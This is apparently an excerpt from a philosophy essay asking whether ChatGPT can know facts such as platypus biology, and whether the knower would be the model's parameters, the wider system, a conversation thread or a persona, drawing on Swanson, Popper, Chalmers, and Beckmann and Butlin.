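New facts are a harder case than new wording. A library can contain all the parts of a new idea, but it can't combine them. In 1986 the American information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical articles reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Both findings had been in the library for years, but the two sets of articles hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a small trial later found that it helped some of them.

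Suppose ChatGPT does something similar with two facts about platypuses that nobody has ever put together. One book says that a certain tick lives only on platypuses, and another says that no platypuses live in the wild in Western Australia. A ranger asks whether she should expect the tick there, and ChatGPT correctly answers that she shouldn't. The ranger now seems to know something that no author knew, so no author can have passed that knowledge on to her. Hila's phrase "in advance" doesn't quite fit either, because the authors established the premises but not the conclusion. Anyone who holds that somebody earlier in the chain must have known the conclusion has to say either that the ranger doesn't know it or that ChatGPT knew it first.

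Farrell and colleagues answer part of this well. They say themselves that models don't just summarise information but reorganise and reconstruct it, as markets and bureaucracies do. When the price of tin rises, the new price reflects what thousands of buyers and sellers know about mines, strikes and orders, though no single person knows it all. A market can therefore produce information that has no author, and nobody concludes that the market knows about tin. Karl Popper went further and described a set of logarithm tables that a computer calculates and prints but nobody ever reads. He thought the tables contained "objective knowledge", which needs no knower.

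The reply about libraries therefore shows that some of the knowledge people get from ChatGPT doesn't belong to the people who wrote its training texts, but it doesn't show that this knowledge belongs to ChatGPT. The comparison with markets has limits too. The ranger can ask ChatGPT why she shouldn't expect the tick, tell it that a zoo in Perth has just imported a platypus, and get a different answer. No one can question the price of tin this way. If ChatGPT's answers change for the right reasons, it is much more like an informant than a market is, whoever wrote its training texts.

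### Which thing would be the knower?

If ChatGPT does know some biology, we still have to ask what "ChatGPT" refers to. It could refer to the bare model or to the system around it, a distinction Shanahan draws, and philosophers have suggested several other candidates.

David Chalmers (2025) argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". Quasi-beliefs are, roughly, states that make sense of behaviour as beliefs would, whether or not they are real beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Chalmers looks for five things in whatever we are talking to: it should actually process what we type and produce the replies, last through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, have the beliefs it appears to have, and be a single unified system.

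The parameters do badly by these standards. A model in the abstract doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different conversations. These objections are weaker for biology, because nobody's knowledge of biology has to change during a conversation, and a model gives much the same answer about platypus eggs in nearly every conversation.

The hardware is a worse candidate, because one chip may work on many conversations at once, and successive turns of a single conversation may run in New York, Texas and California. Chalmers therefore favours the conversation itself. On one version of this view, the candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, which he calls a virtual instance. But a service may switch models partway through, for example from a fast one to one that reasons at length, so Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, which continues through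 such a switch.

Beckmann and Butlin disagree with him about the switch. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them later. A second model can't use these results, so it has to reread the conversation and compute its own. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It had activity for "rabbit" before it began the line, which ended "like a starving rabbit". If another model had taken over after "His hunger", the line might have ended with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin would say that one mind had followed another. Switching models matters less for established biology, since two models that have both learned that platypuses lay eggs will both give that answer. Jonathan Birch thinks too little connects one step with the next for there to be a lasting partner in the conversation, and calls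 the impression of one an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch mainly by pointing to the stored results.

The last candidate is the character. Beckmann and Butlin argue that models have a few stable "personas", such as the helpful assistant, and that a mind might be tied to one of them. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave this some support in 2026 when they found that a model's internal signal for whether a claim is true can change with the persona. But another study from the same year found that when a prompt merely asks a model to play a historical figure, its signals for true and false stay largely the same. So when ChatGPT plays the Victorian naturalist who calls platypus eggs a hoax, something in the network probably still marks "Platypuses lay eggs" as true, and it would be strange to credit that to the naturalist.

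### One answer about Matilda's eggs

Suppose a zookeeper tells ChatGPT that Matilda, a platypus, laid two eggs on Monday, and later in the conversation asks when they should hatch. ChatGPT replies that platypus eggs take about ten days to hatch, so these should hatch around Thursday of next week. The answer combines a fact from biology with a fact from the keeper. Does ChatGPT know when Matilda's eggs are due?

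| Candidate | Has "about ten days"? | Has "laid on Monday"? | Could it know the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parameters | Yes | No | No |
| The whole system, with search | Yes, or it can look it up | Only in this conversation | Perhaps |
| The character | Yes, for the assistant | Yes | Yes for the assistant, no for the naturalist |
| This conversation | Yes, through the model | Yes | Yes |

The "perhaps" is needed because the system is also having millions of other conversations, and in one of them a colleague may have joked that Matilda laid on Friday. If everything users type counted as information for the system, it would have both dates at once. A zoo can be in the same position when one keeper has seen the eggs and another has misread the diary. People argue about what the zoo knew in that case too.

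Search changes the answers again. If the model had never learned how long the eggs take and the software fetched a page giving the time as ten days, the parameters would contain neither fact, but the system and the conversation would contain both.

If a question is only about biology, such as how long platypus eggs take to hatch, the parameters are again a candidate for the knower, and so is every conversation in which ChatGPT could answer it. If conversations are the knowers, millions of them know biology today, most will be over by tonight, and none of them studied it, because the training finished before they began. That is a strange way to describe knowers, though it would be an ordinary way to describe copies of a textbook.

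Speakers probably don't always mean the same thing by "ChatGPT". Someone who says that ChatGPT knows biology expects good answers in a new chat tomorrow, which suggests that she means the model or the system. If the keeper says that ChatGPT knows when Matilda laid her eggs, she means the conversation she has open. Similarly, "newspaper" means a copy when we say that a newspaper is wet, and a company when we say that it has sacked its editor.
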